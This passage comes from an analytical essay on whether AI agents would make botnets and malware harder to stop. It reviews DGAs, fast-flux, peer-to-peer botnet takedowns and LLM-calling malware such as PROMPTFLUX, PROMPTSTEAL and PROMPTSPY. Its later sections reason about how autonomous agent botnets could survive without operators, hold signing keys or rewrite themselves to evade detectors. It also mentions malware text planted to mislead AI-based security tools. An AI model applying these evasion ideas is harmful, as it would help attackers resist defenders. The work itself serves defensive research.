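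Bedep, malware used for advertising fraud in 2014 and 2015, seeded its domain generation algorithm with the euro exchange rates published by the European Central Bank. Gen Digital's *When Malware Authors Study Algebra* (2026) explains that these rates are useful as a seed because every infected machine can read them, but nobody knows them before they are published. Even defenders who knew the algorithm could not prepare months ahead, because they had to wait for the rates and then race the operator to register the names.

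Bedep's operator also had to wait for the exchange rates. The malware produced only about 50 names a week, all ending in .com, and began using Tuesday's rates on Thursday, so a prepared defender had a couple of days to act and needed help from only one registry. The security firm Arbor Networks ran a sinkhole for Bedep for three days, and machines contacted it from about 82,000 IP addresses. An unpredictable seed stops defenders from computing the names before the seed is public, but not afterward. Bedep's short list was easier to deal with than Conficker's long one, even though defenders could have computed Conficker's a year ahead.

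Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, extended the comparison to 43 families and variants. They rebuilt the families' rules for generating domains, computed the names in advance and studied the registration of more than 18 million of them. The precomputed lists reliably identified the malware behind a lookup. *Open SESAME* (2023) put the number of publicly known DGA families at 99.

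Plohmann's 2015 figures also show how few names operators need. Excluding Conficker, which would have dominated the totals, only 0.62% of about 18.5 million names had been registered. Takedowns accounted for nearly three quarters of those registrations, most of them for GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that used a DGA as a backup. Another 9,646 names had been registered before the malware appeared. That leaves about 22,000, or roughly one name in 840, and some of those were researchers' sinkholes.

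DGAs have remained useful to criminals despite being predictable. Malware authors kept using rules that defenders could work out, presumably because defenders often did not get around to blocking the names. This weakens the claim that agents would deprive defenders of their best tool, prediction, which has been decisive only where someone also had the authority and patience to act on it.

### Fast-flux

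Fast-flux protects servers from address blocking. In single fast-flux, the operator changes the addresses listed for a domain name every few minutes. Each address belongs to a compromised machine that relays traffic to a hidden server, so blocking one address does little to cut off that server. In double fast-flux, the operator also rotates the addresses of the name servers, which supply the domain's addresses, so defenders cannot stop the rotation by shutting down one name server.

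Defenders who capture a copy of the malware can learn the domain name but not which addresses will come next, because the operator draws those from whichever compromised machines are available. Stone-Gross and colleagues call the domain name a single point of failure, since whoever controls it can cut off the whole arrangement. Fast-flux's unpredictable addresses don't protect the name, and an inventive AI agent that still depended on one fixed name would have the same problem. Operators can combine fast-flux with a DGA so that both the names and the addresses change.

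Defenders can also detect fast-flux by counting the addresses a domain name returns and the separate networks they belong to, a method Holz and colleagues published in 2008. Large legitimate websites rotate addresses too, but theirs usually belong to a few networks, whereas hijacked home computers are scattered across many internet providers. An operator could rotate addresses more slowly to look ordinary, but each address would then be exposed to blocking for longer.

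Defenders have understood fast-flux for years, as they have DGAs, but attackers still use it where the company responsible for a domain name or server ignores complaints. In April 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint advisory that called fast-flux a national security threat and said many networks still had a gap in their defences against it. The agencies urged internet and DNS providers to detect and block it for their customers.

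### What an agent would change

After a takedown, an infected machine and its operator can reconnect only if they independently choose the same domain. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) gives both the same rule for generating domains, but anyone who captures a copy of the malware can use the rule too. An AI agent could choose domains without a fixed rule, which would keep defenders from computing the list in advance, but the operator couldn't compute it either.

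An agent that shares no naming rule with its operator is unlikely to find the operator's domain by guessing. There are about eight billion possible seven-letter names under a single domain ending. If the operator registered one at random and the agent guessed 500 a day, the agent would need about 30,000 years for an even chance of finding it. A Conficker C machine trying 500 names a day from a shared list would need 69 days. Copies of an agent face the same problem if they lose contact and improvise separately, since each may find a working route to the internet without finding the others.

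The best objection to this argument is that real agents would not guess at random. Two copies of the same model with the same notes might favour the same few places, much as two people lost in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. They could then meet without a written rule. But defenders with a captured copy could run the same model on the same notes and see which places it favours, so the shared tendency would work as a rule, though an imprecise one. Defenders would still have to watch all the likely places while the copies would need only one, which is the same imbalance that favoured Conficker's author.

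The argument is strongest when contact is completely lost, both sides have to find each other, and defenders can close the meeting place once they know where it is. It fails in several other situations.

Malware can also find its servers through a directory that nobody can shut down, such as the blockchain directory that Kimwolf's operators adopted. Analysts can read the directory as easily as infected devices can, but a fixed plan still works, at least until defenders block the devices' access to the directory, so an AI agent would add little.

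An agent still in contact with its operator can agree on a new meeting place before defenders act, and a copy captured earlier would not contain it. Torpig's operators did something similar by hand when they replaced the rule. An agent might do this more often or notice signs of trouble sooner. But ordinary software can change a meeting place on a schedule, so the agent's advantage would be judging when to move.

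An operator might also leave the malware unchanged and use an agent to watch for seized domains and register replacements at any hour. Defenders could use agents to work out a new DGA, but the analysis was already the quick part of their work. Porras and his colleagues described Conficker C within days, while the working group spent most of March contacting registries around the world. Piscitello notes that when domain names change daily, waiting even one day for a court order can delay the response.

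Losing contact with their operators would still defeat the purpose of most criminal botnets, however capable the software on each machine. An agent that steals passwords has to send them to someone, and a botnet whose operators sell attacks has to receive customers' orders. An agent that only spreads and destroys doesn't need outside contact.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of this by cutting an agent's command channel and measuring whether it regained contact. A fair test would include a DGA for comparison and keep the two ends of the channel apart, because an agent could easily succeed if the researchers' instructions told both sides where to look. Researchers could start with a simpler test that involves no malware, asking separate copies of a model to choose a meeting place and counting how often they agree. They could then check how many of those choices a defender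 with the same model would have predicted.

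## Peer-to-peer botnets and the people who updated them

Conficker's author got around the blocking of domain names by having infected machines pass updates to one another. Botnets that rely on this method have no central server for defenders to seize, and some of them survived attacks that would have shut down an ordinary botnet. They may have survived because of this design, which would mean that a fixed plan was already enough to withstand defenders, or because people kept rewriting the software. In the second case, an AI agent that could do the rewriting might keep a botnet running after those people were gone.

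### How infected machines pass on orders

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a peer list, the addresses of some of the other infected machines. It contacts these neighbours regularly, and when one has newer orders or software, it downloads a copy and offers it to others. The operator has to reach only a few machines for an order to spread to the rest. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared the main peer-to-peer botnets of the time and found that most contacted their neighbours at fixed intervals, from 30 seconds to 40 minutes.

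Anyone who reverse-engineers the malware can learn to imitate an infected machine, so operators sign their orders with a private key that only they hold, as Conficker's author did. The Storm botnet's operators did not sign their orders, and in 2008 researchers showed that anybody could make its machines run any program. By November 2012, the operators of every active peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues examined signed their orders.

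Operators cannot protect the peer lists in the same way. Machines join and leave constantly (one botnet gained up to 25,000 new infections a day), so each machine has to accept addresses from unknown machines, and no trusted authority can verify them. Defenders can therefore insert false addresses into the peer lists even if they can't forge orders.

### Crawling, poisoning and sinkholing

Defenders usually begin by crawling. They request one infected machine's peer list, contact every machine on it, request those machines' lists, and so on. Crawlers miss many infected machines because most are behind home routers or firewalls that refuse incoming connections. Defenders can instead use a sensor, a fake infected machine that gets onto peer lists and waits for other machines to contact it. In one day, Rossow and colleagues' crawler found 22,351 addresses in the larger of two Sality networks,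 while their sensor found 912,090.

Defenders next poison the peer lists by replacing their entries with false ones. If the false entries lead to a sinkhole, the machines can no longer pass orders to each other. Defenders can also use dead addresses to break the network apart. Rossow and colleagues prefer sinkholing because it records which machines are infected, so that they can be cleaned, and because defenders can hardly reach a network again after breaking it apart. Either way, defenders also have to close any fallback channel.

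All the botnets in the comparison were open to at least one such attack, though some were much harder to attack than others. Sality scored its neighbours by how reliably they answered and did not replace high-scoring ones with newcomers. ZeroAccess accepted almost anything, yet it was among the longest-lived. A long life is therefore poor evidence of a strong design, since a botnet may survive only because nobody has seriously attacked it.

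### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess made money from click fraud, in which infected machines imitate people clicking on advertisements. Gibb, one of the Symantec engineers who attacked it, reports in *Lessons learned* (2013) that 1.6 to 1.8 million machines were active on an average day in May 2013. Each machine used a list of 256 neighbours and accepted unrequested messages from any address, so Symantec planned to fill these lists with its own servers. The engineers tested the plan from April to June.

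On June 29, before Symantec had started, the operator sent new code to one of the botnet's two main networks. The update removed a type of message that Symantec's plan depended on and added a second peer list with room for about 16 million addresses. That left around 900,000 machines within Symantec's reach. *Symantec battles the ZeroAccess botnet* (BetaNews, 2013) quotes the company as saying it could either start at once or "risk losing the initiative".

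Symantec began sinkholing the other network in mid-July. In the week from July 17, it held an average of 460,000 machines a day, about 58% of the botnet at the time. The company said publicly that it had detached over half a million machines, slightly more than the highest daily count in Gibb's figures, 495,610.

The operator may have learned of the flaw from a research report published in May, which Symantec suggested had prompted the update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Takes Down a Sizeable Chunk of the ZeroAccess Botnet*. Rossow and colleagues presented their comparison that month, including a successful test of poisoning on ZeroAccess, although they had withheld details that operators could use. If Symantec was right, a person read the research, worked out what it implied and released a fix within four to eight weeks, which the software on the infected machines could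 not have done.

In December 2013, Microsoft and European police targeted 18 servers that supplied the click-fraud instructions. They left the peer-to-peer network alone, and the operators used it to send out new instructions within about a day. The fraud resumed briefly, but by morning the new servers were down too. *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (Krebs on Security, 2013) reports that the operators then distributed an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG". Up to two million machines could still pass on instructions, but the operators had stopped sending them for the time being. They resumed click fraud through the network in 2014 and again in early 2015.

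### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which stole more than $100 million from people's bank accounts, has the best-documented history of moves and counter-moves. Its developers added peer-to-peer communication in September 2011, and defenders first poisoned its peer lists in spring 2012. The *2013 Report* (2013) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes how activity fell slowly, then stayed at its low point for 11 days before a new version spread and activity recovered.

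The new version contained a list of internet addresses to ignore, including the researchers' own. *Neutralizing Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Andriesse, 2013) recounts that the operators also flooded the sinkholes with traffic on May 10, 2012. The researchers still kept about 20% of the machines. These were behind home routers and had only sinkholes on their peer lists, so the new version never reached them.

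A second attack sinkholed about 97% of the botnet. It appears to be the one that CERT Polska recorded that autumn, when activity fell almost to nothing within days. This time the software had an automatic fallback. A machine that had gone seven days without an update tried a set of fixed addresses and then the domain names generated by its DGA, where it could obtain a fresh peer list. Andriesse credits this fallback with preventing any lasting effect. After 13 days, the operators distributed a repaired version that made poisoning harder. The botnet's defences eventually included a temporary ban on any address that sent more than ten messages in a minute and a limit on how many neighbours could come from one small block of addresses.

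The botnet probably needed both the seven-day rule, which was pre-programmed, and the repair, which was not. Many machines could receive the new version only because of the rule, and without that version they would have been open to the same attack again.

The defenders also adapted. Two of them told Krebs on Security (2014) that during the first attack they had not known about a separate layer of relays, which infected machines kept using to send stolen data. After two and a half years of study, they planned to close every route at once. On May 30, 2014, they poisoned the peer and relay lists, took over the fallback domains under a court order and shut down the servers behind the relays. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that losing those servers kept the operators from acting in the first few hours. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) reports that machines changed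 relays only when the current one stopped responding, so the defenders needed internet providers to cut some relays off.

The operators did not fight back, which surprised one of the two defenders. He also said that some features added after earlier attacks had been overreactions, and that his side had used them against the botnet. The changes people made to GameOver Zeus had made it harder to attack in some ways and easier in others.

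Published counts of infected machines differ widely. CrowdStrike gave a lower bound of more than two million. A government lawyer told a judge that the operation had freed 350,000, according to Associated Press' *Judge lets US intercept info* (2014). CRN's *DOJ* cites Justice Department figures of 200,407 in June and 137,863 on July 7. Rossow and colleagues' sensor received messages from roughly 140,000 distinct machines in one day in 2012, so the lower figures are probably closer to the botnet's size at any one time.

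On July 10, 41 days after the takeover, a new variant appeared in spam. It had no peer-to-peer network and relied instead on a new DGA and a rented fast-flux service. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* (2014) reports that only 177 infected machines contacted one of its domains in twelve hours, and that the operators of the original network had not regained control of it. The security firm Malcovery took the variant as proof that the criminals had not given up, but Peters (2014) writes in *New GameoverZeuS Variant Found In The Wild* that it was unclear whether the same people were running it.

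### Emotet

Emotet's operators controlled its machines through several tiers of servers rather than a peer-to-peer network, and they sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. On January 27, 2021, Europol announced that police from eight countries had taken control of those servers. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the preceding ten months. Police could now send the machines updates, and German police distributed one that removed Emotet on April 25.

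On November 14, researchers saw TrickBot, a botnet run by allied criminals, installing a new version of Emotet on machines TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022, researchers at Lumen, an American network company, had counted about 130,000 infected machines. People had rebuilt the botnet in 291 days with new encryption and new victims. The software on the old machines played no part because the police had deleted it.

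Emotet's return is better evidence for the resilience of the criminal business behind it than for the resilience of the malware itself. The group's members still had their code, their skills and partners willing to lend them machines.

### Botnets that lost their operators

Mozi spread among routers and video recorders from 2019 and passed signed settings through a public file-sharing network. Chinese security researchers at Netlab reported that Chinese police arrested Mozi's authors in 2021, and estimated that it had infected about 1.5 million devices. Updates stopped, but Mozi went on infecting devices for two more years.

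In August 2023 Mozi's activity collapsed, first in India and about a week later in China. The security company ESET traced the collapse to an update that stopped the original malware, disabled some of the device's services and blocked several ways of connecting to it. Somebody had signed the update with the correct private key. Mozi's signature checks protected it from outsiders, but they also made it easy for whoever held that key to shut it down. ESET suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese authorities who had compelled them to cooperate.

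Sality has a similar but longer history. Its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008, and defenders did not isolate it until August 2026. A later version fixed a serious flaw but formed a separate network, so the original network kept the flaw. In November 2012, the original network was nearly ten times the size of the newer one.

Mozi and Sality show that malware can last for years on instructions written at the start, which weakens the claim that resilience has to come from an operator. They also copied themselves to new victims, whereas GameOver Zeus and ZeroAccess depended largely on spam, booby-trapped websites and paid installations. After the 2014 takeover, GameOver Zeus infections fell by 31% in a month, with internet providers helping customers to clean up. At that rate, the number halves about every eight weeks. A botnet that spreads by itself can replace such losses.

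GameOver Zeus twice recovered its old network after a competent attack on its channel, but Mozi and Sality never did. Their software kept running unattended for years, but it could not repair the weakness that eventually shut each network down.

### Who responded, and how quickly

| Countermeasure | Response | Made by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus lists poisoned, spring 2012 | List of blocked addresses, new version | Operators | About 11 days |
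| GameOver Zeus lists poisoned, autumn 2012 | Switch to fallback addresses and domains | Software | 7 days without an update |
| Same attack | New version | Operators | 13 days |
| ZeroAccess flaw published, May 2013 | Repair of one network | Operator | 4 to 8 weeks |
| ZeroAccess fraud servers hit, December 2013 | New instructions, then surrender | Operators | About a day |
| GameOver Zeus takeover, May 2014 | New, simpler botnet | People, perhaps the same ones | 41 days |
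| Emotet takedown, January 2021 | New botnet | Operators and allies | 291 days |
| Kimwolf servers blocked, 2026 | Replacement servers | Operators | Hours, in several cases |
| Kimwolf domains taken down, December 2025 | Backup on the Tor network | Developers | Weeks |

Kimwolf shows that the division of work has changed little. Defenders also still apply the lesson of 2014. In March 2026 they targeted Kimwolf's servers, domain names and operators together.

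Whenever a botnet regained control of machines it had already infected, a person had written something new and the machines could still receive it. The design kept a route open and the operator decided what to send along it, so recovery depended on both. The design could be copied and left alone for years, but the operator had to do new work after each attack on the botnet, and an agent might take over that work.

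### What an agent could take over

If an operator gave a coding agent the private key and the job of writing repairs, the agent could plausibly cut GameOver Zeus's 13-day repair time to one day. Defenders needed about five months to prepare the second poisoning. If they had kept attacking at that pace, and each attack had disabled the botnet for 13 days, it would already have been working about 92% of the time. One-day repairs would have raised that to about 99%. Faster repairs help most against defenders who can also attack quickly.

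A fast response would have mattered more on May 30, 2014. Poisoning takes time to reach enough machines, and the defenders shut down the back-end servers to prevent a response in the first hours. An agent monitoring the botnet might have reacted before the poisoning reached many of the machines, but it might also have reacted badly. One of the defenders recalled a faulty version of GameOver Zeus that could not receive updates from its peers, which forced the operators to register some of the fallback domains. An agent that releases repairs every few hours has more chances to make that mistake.

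An agent that holds the key on the operator's computer is still a central point of control that police can seize. A more radical proposal is to run agents on the infected machines, so that no arrest would stop them all, but this makes it hard to sign orders safely. If every agent carries the private key, a defender who captures one copy can command all the agents, much as someone once commanded the Mozi botnet, but if no agent carries it, none can issue an order that the others have reason to trust.

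Agents could instead exchange unsigned advice and judge it on its merits. A language model might notice that a neighbour's claims contradict what it has seen, which a peer list can't do. But defenders could run their own agents inside the population and write persuasive lies, which would be a new form of poisoning. No test has shown which side would do better. For some purposes a plain rule is enough. GameOver Zeus's machines could not recognise a sinkhole, but they looked elsewhere after seven days without a signed update, which a sinkhole could not forge.

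### Doing without a command channel

A population of agents could avoid these difficulties by having no command channel. Each copy would carry its goal and decide for itself how to pursue it, so defenders would have no channel to seize or poison. This would suit agents that only spread and destroy, but losing the operator would be a serious drawback for most past uses of botnets.

Without people to run it, a botnet would first lose its supply of money. Sandee and colleagues describe an organisation behind GameOver Zeus with two leaders, support staff and more than 20 affiliates. It also relied on people who moved the stolen funds and on outside suppliers of spam and hosting. The malware could take over a bank account, but people had to turn the account into cash and pay for the next wave of infections. Agents might collect ransoms in cryptocurrency and buy some services themselves. They would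 still need suppliers willing to deal with them and a place to keep the money that defenders could not find by examining a captured copy of an agent.

They would also lose the operators' outside view of the network. The GameOver Zeus operators read what researchers published about them, ran test copies of the malware to find faults in the network, and had a tool for listing the machines they could reach. A single infected machine has information about its neighbours and little else. Agents with internet access could recover part of this view, since the Toronto worm already read public security advisories. It would be harder for them to learn that police were preparing a court order, though GameOver Zeus's operators also seem to have missed this.

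An operator's ability to direct every machine at once is harder to replace. Flooding a bank's website works because thousands of machines hit the same target at the same time, and the thieves behind GameOver Zeus used such floods in their bank frauds. Agents that share a goal but can't communicate might each pick a sensible target without picking the same one. An author could write targets and dates into every copy, but defenders could read them in a captured copy, and the plan would be pre-programmed.

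Finally, when GameOver Zeus's operators found a defence against poisoning, they soon installed it on every machine they could reach. Without a channel, an agent that worked out the same defence could pass it to the copies it made later, but those already running would each have to meet the attack and solve it alone. If the agents did open a channel, they would need a common protocol. Any copy that improved the protocol by itself would risk losing touch with the rest, as the repaired version of Sality was cut off from the larger network that still had the flaw.

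## Rewriting code: mutation engines and language models

Even if malware can still reach its operator, security software on the infected machine may recognise the file and delete it. Since about 1990, malware writers have tried to prevent this by making each copy look different. Language models can also rewrite code, and several malicious programs discovered since 2025 request code from one while they run. The older programs already produced enough different-looking copies and were stopped for other reasons, so whether language models help attackers more depends on what those reasons were.

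### How self-changing malware works

Antivirus software originally relied on signatures. An analyst finds a sequence of bytes that appears in a known piece of malware but not in harmless programs, and the software searches every file for it. A cruder signature is a hash, a short number computed from the whole file, which changes if a single byte changes. Both methods require someone to have already seen the malware or a close variant of it.

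Polymorphic malware encrypts the same body with a new key in each copy, so the encrypted bytes differ. A short routine decrypts the body when the program starts. Defenders could still search for that routine, so a mutation engine inside the malware rewrites it too, replacing instructions with equivalents and inserting others that do nothing. Sality, a botnet that lasted two decades, varied its copies in roughly this way.

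Metamorphic malware has no constant body. Its engine takes the whole program apart, including itself, and writes a new version that does the same job. Such engines are hard to write. Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, had about 14,000 lines of assembly code, and the engine took up roughly 90% of them.

A mutation engine that can choose among four equivalent instructions at each of ten places in a program can produce 4^10 versions, or about a million, and real programs have far more such places. Lists of known files were already useless against this many versions in the 1990s. A language model could produce even more, but that matters little to defenders who no longer depend on such lists.

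### How defenders answered it

Antivirus companies responded to polymorphic code with emulation, which runs a suspicious file inside a simulated computer and lets it decrypt itself. A processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so the malware's constant body has to appear decrypted in memory, where an ordinary signature can detect it.

Malware authors responded with code that waits a long time before decrypting, or does nothing if it finds signs of a simulation. VoidLink, a recent framework for attacking Linux servers, decrypts each protected part of its code only while using it and then encrypts it again, according to Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026). A memory scan is therefore less likely to find all of its code decrypted at once.

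Metamorphic code has no constant body for a scanner to match, but its behaviour stays the same by design. Behavioural detection relies on what a program does rather than how it is written. For example, a program that replaces thousands of documents with encrypted versions in a few minutes is probably ransomware. The weakness of this method is false alarms, since backup software also reads every file and administrators run unusual commands for good reasons. Defenders therefore have to set a threshold for suspicious activity, and malware that works slowly enough may stay under it.

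A model could escape these limits by changing the malware's behaviour as well as its code, or by finding out which versions defenders had caught and avoiding those versions. It could change the behaviour only partly, because ransomware has to encrypt files and a password stealer has to read passwords. But it could vary the tools, order and pace of the steps, and a detection rule that looks for one particular sequence would miss many of the variations.

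### Two theorems about detection

Self-changing malware is not guaranteed to evade detection, though two theorems can seem to imply that it is. Fred Cohen proved one of them in *Computer Viruses* (1984), showing that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, a virus writer could build it into a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if it is classified as harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if classified as harmless and would never spread if classified as a virus.

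This rules out a perfect detector, but a detector could still correctly identify nearly all the malware that people encounter. It could also label a file "unsure" and block it. A company that lets only approved programs run would stop Cohen's contradictory program without analysing it.

Diomidis Spinellis's *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003) deals with a narrower task, recognising altered copies of one known virus of limited length. It shows that a reliable detector for a certain kind of virus could also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method solves this problem for every formula in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

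But Spinellis's result concerns the hardest cases. He built his virus to be hard to recognise, and an ordinary mutation engine need not produce anything like it. Defenders also don't have to prove that a file descends from a particular virus if they can tell from its behaviour that it is malicious.

Neither theorem depends on who or what does the rewriting, so both apply to Simile as much as to a language model. A related result is that no program can decide in general whether two other programs behave alike, so malware cannot always verify that a rewritten version of itself still works. The older engines avoided this problem by making only substitutions that their programmers knew to be safe. A model that rewrites freely offers no such guarantee, so someone or something has to test its output, and running malware as a test may itself attract attention.

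### PROMPTFLUX

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, is the closest known attempt to use a language model as a mutation engine. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a script that prompts Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognise. One variant prompts Gemini to rewrite the script's entire source every hour. Each new version must include the decoy installer that hides the script's activity, the key that gives it access to Gemini, and the instructions for the next rewrite.

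PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. In one version, its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the script. The malware tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts linked to it.

Press accounts suggested something more advanced. SiliconANGLE's headline was *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* reports that PROMPTFLUX and a second program use models to change their behaviour mid-attack. Google's own wording encouraged this impression. In its report, Google refers to tools that alter their behaviour while running, and infers that PROMPTFLUX's author wanted a script that could "evolve over time".

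PROMPTFLUX did not learn, however. Its requests did not change Gemini's parameters, and Google does not describe the script sending Gemini any information about whether antivirus software had caught an earlier version. The script saved Gemini's replies in a log file, which a developer could have used to check them, but Google does not report that the script itself used the log.

Any feedback went through a person. Axios reports that the malware's author uploaded updated versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, probably to see how well they evaded detection. Malware authors have long worked this way, checking what defenders can do and then writing the next version.

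Using a model removed the engine from the file. Analysts of Simile could study the engine that every copy carried, whereas a copy of PROMPTFLUX carries only a request, an access key and the address of a service. Defenders can search for these too, and Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal for code that called Gemini. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a tool, later released by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, that searches files' metadata for embedded requests and AI companies' addresses. Malware authors can disguise these traces, and legitimate programs call AI models too, so the tool also looks for combinations of traces.

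### Requesting code and commands

HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, requests the source code of its second stage from Gemini but does not rewrite itself. The second stage is a small program that downloads and runs another piece of malware. HONESTCUE compiles the code and runs it in memory, so this stage leaves no file on disk for a scanner to examine. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the requests are fixed and look innocent out of context, since many legitimate programs also download a file and run it. This makes it harder for a model's developer to refuse them.

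Even if the code differs each time, it does the same job, so a defender watching behaviour would still see one program fetch and launch another. Google thinks HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report differs from the February account by describing HONESTCUE as requesting help to modify itself. The February account is more credible because it rests on a detailed analysis of samples.

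PROMPTSTEAL seems much more important because APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The malware is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts an open-weight model hosted by the company Hugging Face to generate commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then runs the commands and sends the results to the attackers' server. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

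PROMPTSTEAL's commands are absent from the file, so a signature cannot match them. But the file does contain the malware's requests to the model, which describe in plain English what it is supposed to steal, and this arguably helps analysts. Google says PROMPTSTEAL executes the model's output "blindly". If a security product blocked a command, the model would receive no report of the failure. Later samples were better disguised and contacted the server in a different way, but the malware's developers made those changes.

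PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that uses a language model to write scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files on Windows or Linux. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 and at first mistook it for an active threat. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* (2025) explains that researchers at New York University's engineering school had built it as a proof of concept. It is evidence that a model can supply the working parts of ransomware during an attack, but not that criminals were using models this way.

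In all three programs, people chose the task and the model filled in the details. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a program, CLOSEDQUORUM, that goes further by having several models vote on its next action, though only from a restricted set of choices.

### A feedback loop on a phone screen

PROMPTSPY, the Android program, is the only one of these families with a clear feedback loop. ESET found that it uses Gemini to keep itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, which makes it harder for the user or the system to close. The taps needed to pin an app differ between manufacturers, so a script written for one phone may fail on another.

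PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, including the position of each button. Gemini returns an action, such as a long press at a certain point. The malware carries it out and sends back a description of the new screen. It also keeps the earlier exchanges so that Gemini can follow a task over several steps. The prompt includes an instruction not to assume success without visible evidence, and the loop continues until Gemini confirms that the app is pinned.

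PROMPTSPY is an agent in the full sense, although a very narrow one. It uses a model to adapt to the layout of an unfamiliar phone, which the manufacturer did not design to stop PROMPTSPY. Its defence against users who try to remove it is entirely pre-programmed. It covers buttons containing words such as "Uninstall" with invisible rectangles that absorb the user's taps. A user can defeat this by restarting the phone in safe mode, which disables apps of this kind.

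Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware's developers meant to use the same loop for other tasks, because the malware supplies the goal separately from the main instructions. There is little evidence about victims. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on its customers' devices, but it found a website that had distributed the malware, as well as imitation bank pages apparently aimed at people in Argentina.

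### Code that a model wrote before release

Russia-linked attackers have used the malware CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of filler code, generated by a language model to hide the harmful parts. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places just to look like an ordinary administrative script. CANFAIL still contains the model's explanatory comments, some of which identify blocks of code that the program never uses.

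Both programs are pre-programmed, because the model was used only before the attack began. Malware authors have padded their code with useless instructions for decades. A model makes the padding easier to produce and more coherent, which may help mislead a hurried human analyst, but it does not let the program respond to anything during the attack.

Some malware authors now also try to deceive security tools that use language models. FRUITSHELL, another program that Google has seen in real attacks, contains fixed text intended to mislead these tools. Help Net Security reports that Cisco Talos traced one such text to a security instructor and found it copied into unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

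VoidLink is a harder case because it does adjust to defences. When it starts, it lists the security products on the machine, calculates a risk score and selects a strategy that its other parts follow. On a closely monitored machine, for example, it searches the network for open services more slowly. To hide its files and connections, it uses one of three kinds of rootkit, depending on the version of Linux. It also monitors the machine's normal activity and times its messages to fit, and it deletes itself if it detects tampering.

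Check Point Research calls this "adaptive stealth", but VoidLink is still pre-programmed. Its rules may not cover a new security product, or an old one that behaves unexpectedly, and it can't write new rules.

A model probably wrote VoidLink's existing rules. *Unveiling VoidLink* credited its developers with expertise in several programming languages, but a week later Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction. In this case, AI greatly reduced the work needed to build elaborate pre-programmed evasion, and Simile's engine would presumably take much less work to write today as well.

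Check Point had seen no VoidLink infections when it published its first analysis on January 13, 2026. By February, Cisco Talos had found a group it calls UAT-9921 using VoidLink in campaigns. *New threat actor UAT-9921 deploys VoidLink against enterprise sectors* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the targets were technology and financial organisations. Talos thinks VoidLink's ability to compile components on demand could be a foundation for frameworks in which AI creates new tools during an attack.

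| Malware | Who decides what | When | Does the result go back to the model? | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Author sets task and timing, model rewrites code | While running | No | No, experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Author sets function, model writes code | While running | None described | No known victims, probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Author sets what to steal, model writes commands | While running | No | Yes, in Ukraine |
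| PROMPTLOCK | Researchers set task, model writes scripts | While running | None described by Google | No, academic proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Author sets goal, model chooses each action | While running | Yes, as a new screen | Unconfirmed |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Authors, using filler from a model | Before release | No | Yes, in Ukraine |
| VoidLink | Developer's rules, mostly written by AI | Rules before release, selection while running | No model while running | Yes |

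### Random variation and response to failure

Adaptive evasion requires a program to respond to what defenders did with a new move, and none of the programs in the table does this. VoidLink responds to the defences it finds, but only with moves chosen beforehand. PROMPTFLUX was designed to produce new code on a timer, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Changing code at random carries its own risk. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of producing a version that doesn't work or that happens to resemble something the antivirus software recognises. A copy that rewrites itself every hour then survives *n* hours with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 79% after a day and 18% after a week. On average it lasts about four days. Even if rewriting defeats every new signature, it helps only when defenders would have recognised an unchanged copy sooner than those four days.

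The 1% figure is invented, and real rewrites would not fail independently. Still, a copy that could detect when defenders were about to recognise it might rewrite itself only then and avoid most of the risk.

That knowledge is hard for malware to get. When antivirus software recognises a file, it usually deletes or isolates it at once, so that copy can no longer run and adapt. Something else has to notice the loss, such as a second program on the machine, another infected computer or the attacker's controller. Even then, a copy that stops responding may not have been detected, because the owner may have switched the computer off.

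Researchers could measure how much a model gains from responding to a detector by having it rewrite the same program many times under two conditions. In one, the model would receive accurate reports of which versions the detector had caught. In the other, it would have the same number of attempts but no reports. If both sets of rewrites got past the detector equally often, the model would only have been varying its code, even if the successful versions looked clever.

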